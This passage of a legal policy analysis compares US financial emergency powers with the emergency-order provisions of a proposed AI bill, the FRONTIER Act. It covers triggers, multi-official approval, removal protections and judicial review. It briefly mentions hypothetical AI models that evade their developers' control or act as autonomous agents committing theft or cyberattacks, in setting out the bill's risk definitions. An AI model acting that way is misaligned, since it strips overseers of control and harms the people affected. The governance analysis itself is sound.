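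The most serious dispute over the systemic risk exception was over the words "an" and "or." The exception applies when following the least-cost rule "with respect to an insured depository institution" would cause serious harm. But in October 2008 the Treasury Secretary made what the agencies called a "generic" determination about the whole banking system, and the FDIC used it to guarantee the debts of healthy firms. GAO examined whether a test written for a failing bank could support these actions.

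The agencies relied partly on the Dictionary Act, a general law on how to read federal statutes. Under it, singular words normally include the plural, so "an institution" can mean one or more. They also argued that waiting for banks to fail and then resolving each one cheaply would have worsened the cash shortage and cost more than the guarantees.

The narrower reading requires officials to start from the problems of a particular bank. The debate in Congress before the 1991 act partly supports that reading, because it centered on banks that were too big to fail, not on a market in which sound banks had stopped lending to each other. But GAO found nothing in the act's text or legislative history that clearly ruled out a determination for the whole industry. The FDIC told GAO that before 2008 nobody had considered that systemic risk might come from industry-wide conditions.

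The agencies had a harder time justifying the FDIC's next step, the guarantees. Other parts of the law normally barred the FDIC from helping healthy banks or banks' parent companies. After a determination, though, it could "take other action or provide assistance under this section." The agencies read this as two separate options and classed the guarantees as "other action," which did not have to respect the usual limits. "Assistance under this section" did, apart from the least-cost rule.

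GAO had several objections:

- Congress used "action" and "assistance" interchangeably elsewhere in the same section.
- Congress had expressly waived the least-cost requirements in the exception, and no others.
- The agencies' reading would let the FDIC give any kind of help to any kind of firm, provided that the help was necessary to limit systemic risk.
- The 1991 act was meant to make bank rescues harder, so Congress was unlikely to have created such a broad power within an exception to a cost rule.

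The FDIC's own practice also made its case harder to defend. When it recommended the Citigroup rescue in January 2009, it checked that Citigroup's banks met the law's definition of "troubled." It had not applied that requirement to the guarantees three months earlier. The FDIC explained that Citigroup received "assistance," while the guarantees were "other action."

A later action by Congress favored the agencies' reading. In May 2009, it allowed the FDIC to charge bank holding companies for losses under the exception and did not stop the FDIC from helping those companies. GAO concluded that there was some support for the agencies' reading but also many unanswered questions, and advised Congress to clarify the law. Congress did so in the Dodd-Frank Act.

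This argument was about who could receive help and in what form, so a numerical definition of "serious" would not have prevented it. An AI law could have the same problem. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act refers to "a frontier model," but several companies' models might share a weakness, or agents built on different models might cause harm together. The Secretary of Commerce could probably issue several orders at once, but it is less clear whether the Secretary could add up the models' potential harm to reach the bill's minimum.

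### The case for flexible words

The main argument for broadly worded triggers is that the next crisis may differ from the last. If Congress had listed emergencies in 1991, it would probably have put the failure of a giant bank at the top. In the following decades, officials faced a freeze in lending between banks, a pandemic, and a bank run led by technology companies, and they could apply the same brief standard to all three.

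Firms can also plan around a precise threshold. A company has a reason to stay just below it if crossing it brings tighter supervision, and a reason to grow past it if crossing it brings protection in a crisis. For example, if the FDIC could protect uninsured depositors only at banks with more than $100 billion of assets, a bank with $95 billion might buy a competitor to offer its large customers more safety.

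Vague wording is harder for firms to plan around, but it also gives officials more room to act for bad reasons. A related problem arose with Lehman, when officials could cite a loosely worded condition to explain a refusal they may have made on other grounds.

### Menon's case for factual triggers

Menon (2026) argues in *Clarity Before Crisis* that Congress should specify in law, in advance, which facts justify emergency action. Menon, a law student at the University of Virginia, thinks vague powers lead agencies to improvise and to act in cases that do not clearly merit it. He thinks vague powers also leave Congress and the courts with little to measure a decision against. He proposes "legible emergency powers," under which a statute would specify the triggering facts, the permitted actions, how long they may last and what officials must disclose.

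He offers two existing laws as models. To declare a major disaster under the Stafford Act, the federal disaster relief law, the President must find that a natural catastrophe, such as a hurricane, earthquake, mudslide or drought, has caused damage severe enough to warrant federal help. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can control civilian supplies of a material only if the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and if there is no other way to meet defense needs without seriously disrupting the market.

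Menon suggests that Congress could similarly list the financial events that count as "unusual and exigent," and write the procedures for emergency lending instead of leaving them to the Fed. He accepts that this would reduce flexibility, because officials could not act unless a listed event had occurred. He thinks the loss is worthwhile because officials could then act without fearing that a court would later find they had no authority.

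Others object that Congress lacks the expertise to write such detailed rules and should leave them to the agencies. Menon replies that political appointees, rather than experts, would probably make the decisions anyway. He cites a 2025 executive order that removed civil service protections from some career officials, and a 2020 Supreme Court ruling that let the President dismiss the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. Congress could also hire its own experts. One of his examples is the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in the 1970s but stopped funding in 1995.

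This is a good answer to the claim that vague laws put experts in charge, but his two models are less precise than he suggests. The Stafford Act is specific about the kind of event, but the President still has to judge whether the damage is of "sufficient severity and magnitude." The last finding under the Defense Production Act depends on whether a disruption would cause "appreciable hardship." Both laws combine a factual test with one that requires judgment.

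Menon also does not provide the list of financial events, which would be the hardest part to draft. Congress tried something similar in 2010, when it defined the "liquidity event" that must occur before an industry-wide debt guarantee. The definition describes particular breakdowns in financial markets, but officials must still decide whether a fall in lending is "exceptional" or "unusual."

The Defense Production Act divides one large judgment into several smaller findings, and a reviewer can check the evidence for each. Congress could do the same for finance or AI without setting numerical thresholds.

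### Would a size test have caught Silicon Valley Bank?

Menon mentions Silicon Valley Bank as a case where officials used a vague power even though the bank was only the sixteenth-largest in the country. Suppose Congress had limited the systemic risk exception to the ten largest banks. That limit would have covered Citigroup, the third-largest US banking organization when officials acted in 2008, and Wachovia, the fourth-largest. It would have excluded Silicon Valley Bank, and the FDIC would have had to follow the least-cost rule for that bank.

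A dollar limit could easily have had the same result. Silicon Valley Bank had a little over $200 billion in assets, below the $250 billion line for stricter supervision. Congress could have covered it by drawing the line at the sixteen largest banks, but nobody would have had a reason to pick that number before March 2023, and it would still have missed Signature, which was smaller. A line low enough to include both would also cover many banks that could fail with little effect on anyone else.

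Size was a poor guide because the danger came mainly from the banks' depositors. Most of the deposits at both banks were uninsured, and other banks had similar customers and similar losses. A test based on withdrawals might work better. For example, the law could cover any bank that loses a fifth of its deposits within a day, if more than half of its deposits are uninsured. Both banks would have met this test or come very close.

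But it is easy to write a rule that fits two past cases. This one would not have helped in the credit freeze of October 2008. It also measures only the run at the failed bank, while the exception depends on what will happen elsewhere if the FDIC follows the least-cost rule.

Size alone seems more likely to have been the wrong test in 2023, because 22 banks suffered runs. The evidence on whether the rescue was necessary is mixed, though, and if it was unnecessary, the size test would have given the right answer.

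### The numbers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act combines numbers with a list of events, roughly as Menon recommends. In the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a certain amount of harm. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

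- gives help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

An AI agent that seemed likely to steal $200 million and hurt nobody would not meet the bill's thresholds. Falls in share prices do not count as lost property, so the Secretary could not count a stock market drop after a cyberattack toward the $1 billion. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office gives the threshold for people harmed as "50+," but under the bill itself the harm would have to reach at least 51 people.

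The list also excludes some very large harms. Suppose engineers were properly supervising a model that helped run a power grid, and an accidental error by the model caused a blackout that killed 100 people. This would probably not be a catastrophic risk under the bill, because the model would not have attacked anything, escaped control or helped to make a weapon. The definition also excludes lawful federal activity, which would presumably cover much military use.

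The bill sets no minimum probability for a "material" risk. Suppose one model has a 1 in 10 chance of causing 60 deaths, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 100,000. The expected number of deaths is 6 for the first model and 100 for the second. A Secretary who treated only risks above 5 percent as material could issue an order stopping the first model but not the second, although the second has about 17 times as many expected deaths. Another Secretary might consider both risks material because the possible harm is so great.

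Other terms could be just as hard to apply. If an AI agent stole $2,000 from each of 600,000 people, the total would be $1.2 billion, but a developer could argue these were 600,000 separate incidents. If a person started an agent in the morning and checked on it at night, officials would have to decide whether that was meaningful oversight. The bill's list of definitions does not cover "single incident," "serious injury," "cyber weapon" or "evading control."

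The bill excludes information that people can get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model), so information available only from a rival's free model would not be excluded. But the weapons route separately requires help that is "not publicly available," and a developer could still argue that anyone can get the same help from the rival. The exclusion suggests that the drafters did not want this defense to work, but they did not clearly rule it out.

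The Secretary can use the emergency power only against a frontier model, so developers might also try to stay below 10^26 training operations. The bill makes this harder by counting later fine-tuning and other substantial modifications along with the original training. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. If better methods let a company build an equally dangerous model below the threshold, Congress would have to change the law before the Secretary could issue an order against that model.

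### What "imminent" means

An emergency order requires an "imminent catastrophic risk," which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending." On a literal reading, this is broader than the usual meaning of "imminent," which is "about to happen," because a risk can be present today even if the disaster would be three years away. Every model that now poses a catastrophic risk would therefore also pose an imminent one, and the word "imminent" would add almost nothing.

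A developer would reply that Congress must have meant the word to have some effect, so the harm has to be close. That seems the more natural reading, but it leaves open whether "close" means hours or months. The procedure suggests it need not mean hours. A developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, so some imminent risks must leave time for both. Final orders can also be renewed after 90 days, so a danger could apparently remain "impending" for months. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order, so this uncertainty could hurt the government as well.

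The bill also gives officials little guidance on what to compare the danger with. The basic finding under Section 8 concerns only the danger the model presents, whereas the systemic risk exception also requires a finding that the action would help. If thieves had already copied a model, stopping its developer from running it might do little good, even though the developer's own use still met the Section 8 test.

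The test also does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks. The outside organizations that check developers' safety work would weigh them, because the bill defines acceptable safety as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Leaving benefits out of an emergency decision may be reasonable, when there is little time to estimate them. The benefits would still matter when the Secretary chose between shutting a model down and restricting one of its uses.

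These definitions may change because the bill is being rewritten. The new text was still not public on November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

If the sponsors want a more factual trigger, they could start with the July bill's requirement that developers report "critical safety incidents," which include theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model. These events are easier to verify than an imminent catastrophe. Congress could require the Secretary to decide within a few days of such a report whether to issue an order, and to record the reasons either way. The Secretary could still act against unlisted dangers. The main weakness is that developers would usually be the first to know about an incident, and a company that feared an order might be slow to conclude that it had lost control.

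## How many officials must agree

Someone must decide whether the facts meet even a precise trigger. The financial laws divide this decision among several officials, while the FRONTIER Act gives it to one. A law may name more officials than must agree, because some can block the decision and others can only give an opinion.

A board decides by vote, and one dissenting member usually cannot stop the others. A recommendation is a formal proposal that the person deciding may reject. Consultation means that the person deciding must ask for an opinion but can ignore it. A veto is the power to stop an action by refusing to agree.

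If the law forbids an action unless a board recommends it, the board in effect has a veto. In the table, a step counts as a key only if it can block the action.

| Procedure | Who | Role | Key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk exception | FDIC board | Votes on a required recommendation | Yes |
| | Federal Reserve Board | Votes on a required recommendation | Yes |
| | Treasury Secretary | Makes the determination | Yes |
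| | President | Gives an opinion | No |
| Section 13(3) lending | Federal Reserve Board | Votes to authorize the lending | Yes |
| | Treasury Secretary | Has a veto | Yes |
| FSOC designation | The council | Votes | Yes |
| | Treasury Secretary | Has a veto within the council's vote | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act order | Secretary of Commerce | Makes the finding and issues the order | Yes |
| | Under Secretary for AI Security | Gives an opinion | No |

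All three financial procedures require the Treasury Secretary's agreement, but the Secretary cannot carry out any of them alone. The President's agreement is not formally required. A recommendation does not oblige the Secretary to act. In 2009, for example, a plan to guarantee Bank of America's assets went unsigned.

### How extra keys change the mistakes

Suppose three officials each judge whether there is an emergency. Each wrongly sees one 10 percent of the time when there is none, and misses a real one 10 percent of the time. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so one official's error does not make another's more likely.

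If all three must agree, a false alarm requires three mistakes at once, which has a 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent, chance of happening. But a single mistake is enough to miss a real emergency. The chance that all three recognize one is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 percent, so the procedure misses 27.1 percent of real emergencies.

If two of the three are enough, a false alarm requires at least two mistakes. The chance of exactly two is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7 percent, and the chance of three is 0.1 percent. Missing a real emergency also requires at least two mistakes, so both error rates are 2.8 percent.

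| Rule | False alarms | Missed emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of three can act | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring two of three officials to agree looks best, but the choice also depends on how many scares are real. If officials seriously considered acting on 100 occasions, ten of them real emergencies, a rule requiring all three to agree would produce on average 0.1 false alarms and 2.7 missed emergencies. A two-of-three rule would produce 2.5 false alarms and 0.3 missed emergencies. The looser rule prevents about 2.4 misses and adds about 2.4 false alarms, so it is better if a miss does more harm than a false alarm. If only one of the 100 scares were real, a miss would have to be 11 times as harmful as a false alarm to justify the looser rule.

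The 10 percent figures are invented, and the historical record cannot supply real ones. Both boards recommended the systemic risk exception in all six cases that the Congressional Research Service counts as uses of it. Every proposal may have been sound, or officials may have dropped the weak ones in private before a vote.

### Keys that share information or a boss

In 2023 the three agencies that had to agree relied on shared evidence. GAO found that FDIC and Fed staff coordinated their analysis, and that the Treasury had learned from the other agencies that runs were spreading. This was sensible with so little time, but it meant that one set of wrong figures could have misled all three.

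Requiring several officials to agree prevents fewer false alarms when they rely on the same information. Suppose a joint briefing misleads all three officials 5 percent of the time. The rest of the time, they make independent mistakes, just often enough to bring each official's total error rate to 10 percent. Requiring all three to agree then gives a false alarm rate of about 5 percent, 50 times the rate if all their errors were independent, and still misses 19 percent of real emergencies. If the officials only repeated the briefing, requiring three signatures would give the same error rates as requiring one.

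In an AI emergency, the officials might all depend on the developer's own records and the same few specialists. Requiring a second official to agree would therefore be a stronger safeguard if that official had another source of evidence, such as outside testers or intelligence reports.

A shared boss causes a similar problem. Suppose two of the three officials always do what the President wants, and the President is wrong 10 percent of the time in each direction. Under a two-of-three rule, the President in effect decides every case, and the error rates return to 10 percent, the same as with one official. If all three must agree, the remaining official can still refuse, which gives 1 percent false alarms and 19 percent misses.

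### Who can dismiss the keyholders

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court decided two cases about the President's power to dismiss officials. One, *Trump v. Slaughter*, concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Its commissioners served seven-year terms, and the law let the President remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In 2025 President Trump fired both Democratic commissioners without citing any of these grounds, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

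She lost six to three. The majority held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, so he must be able to dismiss those who use it on his behalf. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect the same commission's members from dismissal without cause.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) highlights the majority's broad test, under which an agency uses executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". Ordering a company to stop running an AI model would seem to fit that description exactly. Congress therefore probably could not give an AI safety commission the power to issue such orders and also protect its members from dismissal.

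The other case, *Trump v. Cook* (2026), was about the Fed. In August 2025, Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor on the Federal Reserve Board, over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. No President had tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. Five of the nine Supreme Court justices let her keep her seat while her lawsuit continued. They held that the law can protect governors from dismissal without cause, because the Fed follows in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, early national banks that Congress had shielded from presidential control.

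The President must also tell a governor what the evidence is and allow time for a response before deciding on removal. The justices did not fully define "cause," but they set a substantial threshold and left open whether the allegation against Cook meets it. They were concerned that if a governor could be removed for any alleged misstep, the threat would weigh on the governor "as he decided what to say and how to vote." An emergency procedure that requires several officials to agree depends on this kind of independence.

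The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Fed as the only exception so far to the general rule in *Slaughter*. The President can dismiss the Treasury Secretary at will. Three of the FDIC's five directors have six-year terms, but the law sets no limit on removing them. The President can also dismiss the other two, the Comptroller of the Currency and the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

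Only one of the three approvals that the systemic risk exception requires, the Fed's, comes from officials with protected jobs. The Fed can therefore block an unjustified determination, but it cannot force a justified one if the President opposes it. FSOC offers less protection, because the Fed's chair has only one of its ten votes and probably nobody else on the council has secure tenure.

The ruling would also weaken a design that Congress once used. The U.S. Code's *Emergency Loan Guarantee Board; establishment; membership; voting* describes a board, created in August 1971, of the Treasury Secretary and the chairs of the Fed and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It decided by majority vote, so two of the three members had to agree. A President could now probably control two of those votes.

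Officials whom the President can dismiss may still be a real check. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his Attorney General to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The Attorney General and his deputy both refused and left office that evening, before a third official carried out the order. The firing badly damaged Nixon politically. Requiring a second signature at least forces a President to replace a reluctant official in public.

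Congress can also require Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members present, or a supermajority that needs votes from both parties, according to the Congressional Research Service. But a supermajority requirement does little if the President has already dismissed the other party's members, as Trump did at the FTC. A minimum attendance rule would stop the remaining members from acting alone, but in an emergency it might leave nobody able to act. The Congressional Research Service also warns that such rules could keep an agency from acting quickly.

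### Empty seats and missing officials

An emergency loan under Section 13(3) normally needs the votes of five Federal Reserve governors. The Board has seven seats, so when all are filled, two governors can vote no without stopping the loan.

A separate provision, 12 U.S.C. 248(r), covers vacancies. According to PolicyRisk, when fewer than five governors are in office, they can take an action that needs five votes if they all agree. The Federal Reserve's *Emergency Credit* describes another rule for when governors are in office but unavailable. If only two to four are available, they can approve an emergency loan unanimously, subject to extra conditions.

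The rule for industry-wide debt guarantees adjusts more smoothly to vacancies because the U.S. Code requires agreement from two-thirds of the members "then serving" on each board. The table compares the two rules for the Fed, assuming every governor in office is available.

| Governors in office | Yes votes for an emergency loan | Yes votes for a debt guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 |
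| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |

Emergency lending requires five votes from a seven-member board, so with two vacancies, a rule meant to require broad agreement requires unanimity. If each governor has an independent 10 percent chance of missing a real emergency, a full board fails to reach five votes about 3 percent of the time, and a board of five fails 41 percent of the time. The gap would be smaller in practice because governors discuss the evidence and influence one another.

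The systemic risk exception requires the votes of two-thirds of each board's members, but the statute omits the words "then serving," so it is unclear whether empty seats count. If they do, the FDIC's five-seat board would need four votes, and could not recommend the exception with only three directors in office. If they don't, two of those three directors would be enough. An AI law should settle this in its text, because lawyers might otherwise have to argue about it during an emergency. It should also name a deputy for each official whose agreement is required.

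### One signature in the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce alone could issue, renew and lift an emergency order. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, but this is a weak check because the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and the U.S. House text expressly denies that official a veto.

The Under Secretary would probably know more about the subject than the Secretary, having written the minimum requirements for developers' safety plans and licensed the outside organizations that check them. But the Secretary could issue a provisional order against the Under Secretary's advice and without any technical assessment. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary could choose the hearing officer and would make the final decision.

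There is a good case for requiring only one signature. A single official can act within minutes, and everybody knows whom to blame if the decision is wrong. The majority in *Slaughter* made a similar argument about the presidency. In most of the early American states, the governor could act only with a council's consent, but the framers of the Constitution chose a stronger executive. Officials who share a decision can each wait for somebody else to go first. The bill also limits the harm of a false alarm by capping provisional orders at 45 days.

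The argument against letting one official decide is that the outcome depends too heavily on that person's errors and loyalties. The Commerce Department's main job is to promote American business, so its Secretary may be slow to shut down one of the country's most valuable companies. A Secretary might also use an order to punish a company that the President dislikes. The bill's exclusivity clause increases the risk of delay because other federal officials generally could not step in.

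A compromise would require one signature for the provisional order and two for the final one. With the same 10 percent error rates, a second independent official would cut the share of false alarms that become final orders from 10 percent to 1 percent. The Secretary would still miss 10 percent of real emergencies, and the second official would wrongly end the restriction in another 9 percent. In that 9 percent, though, the model would already have been restricted for up to 45 days. By then both officials should have better evidence, so their error rates would probably be lower.

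This arrangement would not help when the Secretary wrongly refuses to act. Congress could reduce those cases by letting either of two officials issue the provisional order. That would cut misses to 1 percent but raise false alarms to 19 percent, which is tolerable only if short orders do little damage. A short order might do a great deal of damage if it covered a model that hospitals or banks rely on every day.

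### Who could hold another key

No existing body combines technical knowledge of AI with independence from the President. The table gives a rough assessment of the main candidates.

| Body | What it would add | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Homeland Security | Experience of cyberattacks on essential services | Depth in judging what an AI model can do |
| Department of Energy | Laboratories with expertise in nuclear weapons, biology and large computers | Knowledge of how companies run and sell models |
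| Director of National Intelligence | Secret information about foreign attackers and stolen models | Evidence that it can easily show to the public |
| Treasury | Experience with emergency determinations | Technical knowledge of AI |
| Federal Reserve Board | Members with protected jobs | Technical knowledge of AI, and a clear constitutional basis |
| A federal court | Judges with life tenure | Technical staff, and the power to act before somebody brings a case |

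Homeland Security may be the most natural second department to sign off in the case of a cyberattack, and Energy in the case of a weapons risk. The simplest way to combine the FRONTIER Act with the AI Kill Switch Act would be to require both Commerce and Homeland Security to agree to a final order. Both Secretaries work for the President, however, so this would mainly add expertise, and it would protect against honest mistakes better than against political pressure.

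The Fed's independence makes it attractive, but the justices who upheld that independence declined, in a footnote, to suggest that Congress could give the Fed more regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Deciding whether to switch off an AI model is far removed from setting interest rates. If Congress gave the Fed that job, a developer could challenge a shutdown order on constitutional grounds, and the lawsuit might put the Fed's existing independence at risk.

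Congress could also require a technical panel's written recommendation before a final order, just as a systemic-risk determination requires the FDIC's recommendation. The FRONTIER Act already provides for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, though only to advise on licensing the outside organizations. Panel members would need access to the model and the developer's records, and they could not have financial ties to the developer or its rivals. Independent members may be hard to find because many of the leading experts work for one of the companies.

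## What courts can review, and when

The orderly liquidation authority in the Dodd-Frank Act lets the FDIC wind down a failing financial company, but if the company objects, a court hears the case before the government acts. Courts review other emergency decisions afterward, sometimes years after the crisis, and some decisions never reach a court.

### A judge with 24 hours

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, a takeover needs three approvals. The FDIC and Fed boards must each recommend it by a vote of two-thirds of the members then serving, and the Treasury Secretary must make the determination. If the company's largest American business is a securities firm, as Lehman's was, the Securities and Exchange Commission votes instead of the FDIC. For an insurer such as AIG, the director of the Federal Insurance Office, a part of the Treasury, takes the FDIC's place. The recommendation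 must explain why ordinary bankruptcy would not be suitable and how likely a private deal is to prevent the failure.

If the company's board consents, the Secretary can appoint the FDIC as receiver without going to court. If the board refuses, the Secretary must petition the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The petition is secret, presumably because news of it could start a run. Anyone who recklessly reveals it risks up to five years in prison. The company can oppose the petition at a closed hearing.

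If the Secretary files at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the judge has until 6 p.m. on Saturday to decide. If the judge approves the petition, the FDIC can take over at once. A judge who rejects it must immediately give written reasons, and the Secretary can correct the petition and refile it. If the judge has not decided by the deadline, the petition succeeds automatically and the liquidation begins.

The judge may consider only whether the company is in default or in danger of default, and whether it is a "financial company". That term covers bank holding companies, companies that FSOC has designated, and companies that get at least 85 percent of their revenue from finance. A conglomerate that gets 80 percent of its revenue from lending and 20 percent from aircraft engines would normally fall outside the definition.

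On both questions, the judge asks only whether the Secretary's conclusion was "arbitrary and capricious". Under this standard, the court checks whether officials considered the relevant facts and gave reasons that fit the evidence, without deciding what it would have done itself.

The judge cannot review the most important finding, that the company's failure would endanger the financial system. On appeal, the higher courts can consider only the same two questions, and nobody can pause the liquidation in the meantime. By the time an appeals court ruled, the FDIC might have sold much of the company.

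Still, the hearing helps protect healthy companies from being seized for political reasons, because the Secretary would have to show a judge evidence that the company was failing. Congress also seems to have given the court questions it could answer in time. A judge can examine a company's debts and cash in a day, but even specialists find it hard to predict the wider effects of a failure.

The same division could work for an AI emergency. A judge could decide quickly whether a company's model meets the legal definition of a frontier model, or whether someone has copied its weights. It would be much harder to decide overnight whether the model could help somebody build a biological weapon.

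### A lawsuit that came too early

The government appears never to have used the orderly liquidation authority, so no company has tested the 24-hour procedure. Some states tried to challenge the authority in advance by joining a lawsuit that State National Bank, a small Texas bank, had brought against several parts of the Dodd-Frank Act.

The states argued that the liquidation power violates the Constitution's requirement of uniform bankruptcy laws because it lets the government change which creditors are paid first. Hall Approved's *State Natl Bank of Big Spring v. Jacob Lew* also lists claims that Congress had delegated too much power and denied creditors due process. To show harm, the states said that the possibility of a liquidation had already made their investments in bank securities less valuable, according to JD Supra.

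The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the states' challenge in July 2015, in an opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, who later joined the Supreme Court (Kavanaugh, 2015). It held that the states lacked standing, because they had not shown an actual injury of the kind a court can address, and that their claim was not ripe, because the dispute was still too hypothetical to decide (Justia, *State Nat'l Bank of Big Spring v. Lew*, 2015). The court added that the states could sue if the government used the power and injured them (Holland & Knight, 2015). It let the bank continue its challenge to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau because the bureau already regulated the bank.

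In January 2019 the Supreme Court declined to hear a later appeal, whose main question also concerned the bureau. The constitutional objections to orderly liquidation therefore remain undecided. A creditor who wants to raise them has to wait for a takeover, which no court can stop during an appeal. Quimbee's *State National Bank of Big Spring v. Lew* describes some protection afterwards, since creditors can go to court over rejected claims and must get at least as much as they would in an ordinary bankruptcy liquidation.

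An AI developer might be able to sue earlier than the states could. The FRONTIER Act would impose duties on large developers from the start, so a developer would be more like the bank that the bureau regulated than like the states that feared a future liquidation. But a court could decide that a challenge to the emergency power had to wait for an emergency order.

### Winning without being paid

The lawsuits over AIG show how little a court victory can change after a rescue. Starr International, a company run by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, was one of AIG's largest shareholders and objected to the 79.9 percent stake the government took in return for the Fed's 2008 loan. Its suit against the New York Fed failed in 2012 and again on appeal in 2014. Starr also sued the federal government in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the United States.

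In June 2015, Judge Thomas Wheeler ruled that Section 13(3) had not allowed the Fed to take the stake in AIG. The law let the Fed charge interest on a loan, but it did not mention taking ownership of the borrower. He awarded no damages because AIG would probably have gone bankrupt without the loan. If the rescued company was worth $50 billion, for example, the old shareholders' remaining fifth was worth about $10 billion, while in a bankruptcy they would probably have had nothing.

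Both sides appealed. In May 2017, a higher court held that Starr had no standing, because any injury belonged to AIG and only AIG could sue over it. AIG's board had decided in 2013 not to sue. The higher court threw out the ruling that the Fed had acted illegally but did not decide whether that ruling was correct, which left the legal question open again almost nine years after the loan.

The decision on standing also shows why courts never properly review some emergency actions. A company that has just accepted a rescue rarely wants to sue its rescuer, and the taxpayers who carry the risk usually cannot. An AI developer ordered to shut down its product, however, would be clearly harmed and would have the money and motive to sue. Courts may therefore be a better check on orders that restrain companies than on decisions to help them.

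A different dispute followed the rescue of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors in 2023. The bank's parent company, SVB Financial Group, had about $1.93 billion on deposit there. The FDIC stopped the parent from withdrawing the money, saying it might have claims against the parent over the bank's collapse. After filing for bankruptcy, the parent sued in July 2023, arguing that officials had promised to protect every depositor. The case moved to a federal court in California and was still pending in early 2025.

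The failed bank's parent company does not dispute the systemic-risk determination, because it wants to benefit from it. The dispute is over whether a promise to all depositors includes the parent, and whether the FDIC can withhold the parent's money to cover other claims. Officials who write an emergency order over a weekend may leave gaps like this one for a court to fill.

### How MetLife won

MetLife had more success because it was challenging a slow decision with a long written record. It sued soon after FSOC designated it in December 2014, and Judge Rosemary Collyer ruled for it in March 2016. She did not decide whether MetLife was dangerous. She found that the council had reached its decision in the wrong way, for three main reasons:

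- The council's 2012 guidance had promised to consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. In MetLife's case the council assumed the distress and examined only its effects, without admitting that it had changed its approach.
- The council did not estimate the losses that other firms would suffer, so its prediction of wider damage rested on assumptions that nobody could check.
- The council refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife, although the Supreme Court had ruled in 2015, in *Michigan v. EPA*, that a regulator had to weigh costs before deciding that a rule was appropriate.

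The Obama administration appealed, but the Trump administration dropped the case in January 2018, before any higher court had ruled. Other judges do not have to follow Collyer's decision, so the council was free to drop its cost-benefit analysis in 2023. A company designated under the 2023 guidance could make MetLife's argument again, but it might not win.

The case also shows how officials can create legal limits for themselves. Congress had not told the council to study a company's vulnerability, but the council had said that it would. Similarly, under the FRONTIER Act, if the Secretary of Commerce publishes methods for judging catastrophic risk, a developer could ask a court to set aside a final order that did not apply them.

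### What changed in 2024

Under the 1984 case *Chevron*, courts had to accept the responsible agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court abandoned this rule in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means. They can consider the agency's view, but can't accept it just because the law is ambiguous.

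The end of *Chevron* deference affects disputes about what a statute means more than disputes about facts. In 2008, the agencies read the phrase "take other action" in the systemic risk exception as permission to guarantee the debts of healthy firms. Under *Chevron*, a judge who thought this reading was reasonable but not the best one would have had to accept it. Today the judge would reject it. If a bank instead argued that officials had overestimated the chance of runs at other banks, the judge would still only decide whether their conclusion was arbitrary.

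The new rule would let a judge decide whether 600,000 small thefts by one AI agent count as a "single incident" under the FRONTIER Act. The judge would probably defer to the Secretary on whether the agent was likely to commit the thefts. Congress can also pass a law that explicitly leaves a choice to an agency, and courts should then respect the agency's choice within the limits of that law.

The major questions doctrine could matter even more in a crisis. Under this doctrine, which the Supreme Court named in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political significance. Most financial rescues involve large sums and rely on vaguely worded statutes. Steele (2024) warns in *Major Questions' Quiet Crisis* that applying the doctrine to finance would limit the banking agencies' authority.

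An AI shutdown order would be far less vulnerable to legal challenge under the FRONTIER Act than under the Defense Production Act, because the FRONTIER bill explicitly allows the Secretary to suspend a model.

### Would judges stop false alarms?

Samer Saffarini welcomes the new skepticism. In *Judicial Review of Emergency Powers in Banking and Financial Regulation* (2025), he argues that regulators have misused emergency powers several times since 2008, either by using them routinely or by using them when there was no real emergency. He thinks that when regulators "cry wolf" too often, banks come to expect help, which encourages them to take risks. He does not want courts to remove all discretion, but he hopes that officials who expect to defend a decision in court will keep these powers for genuine crises.

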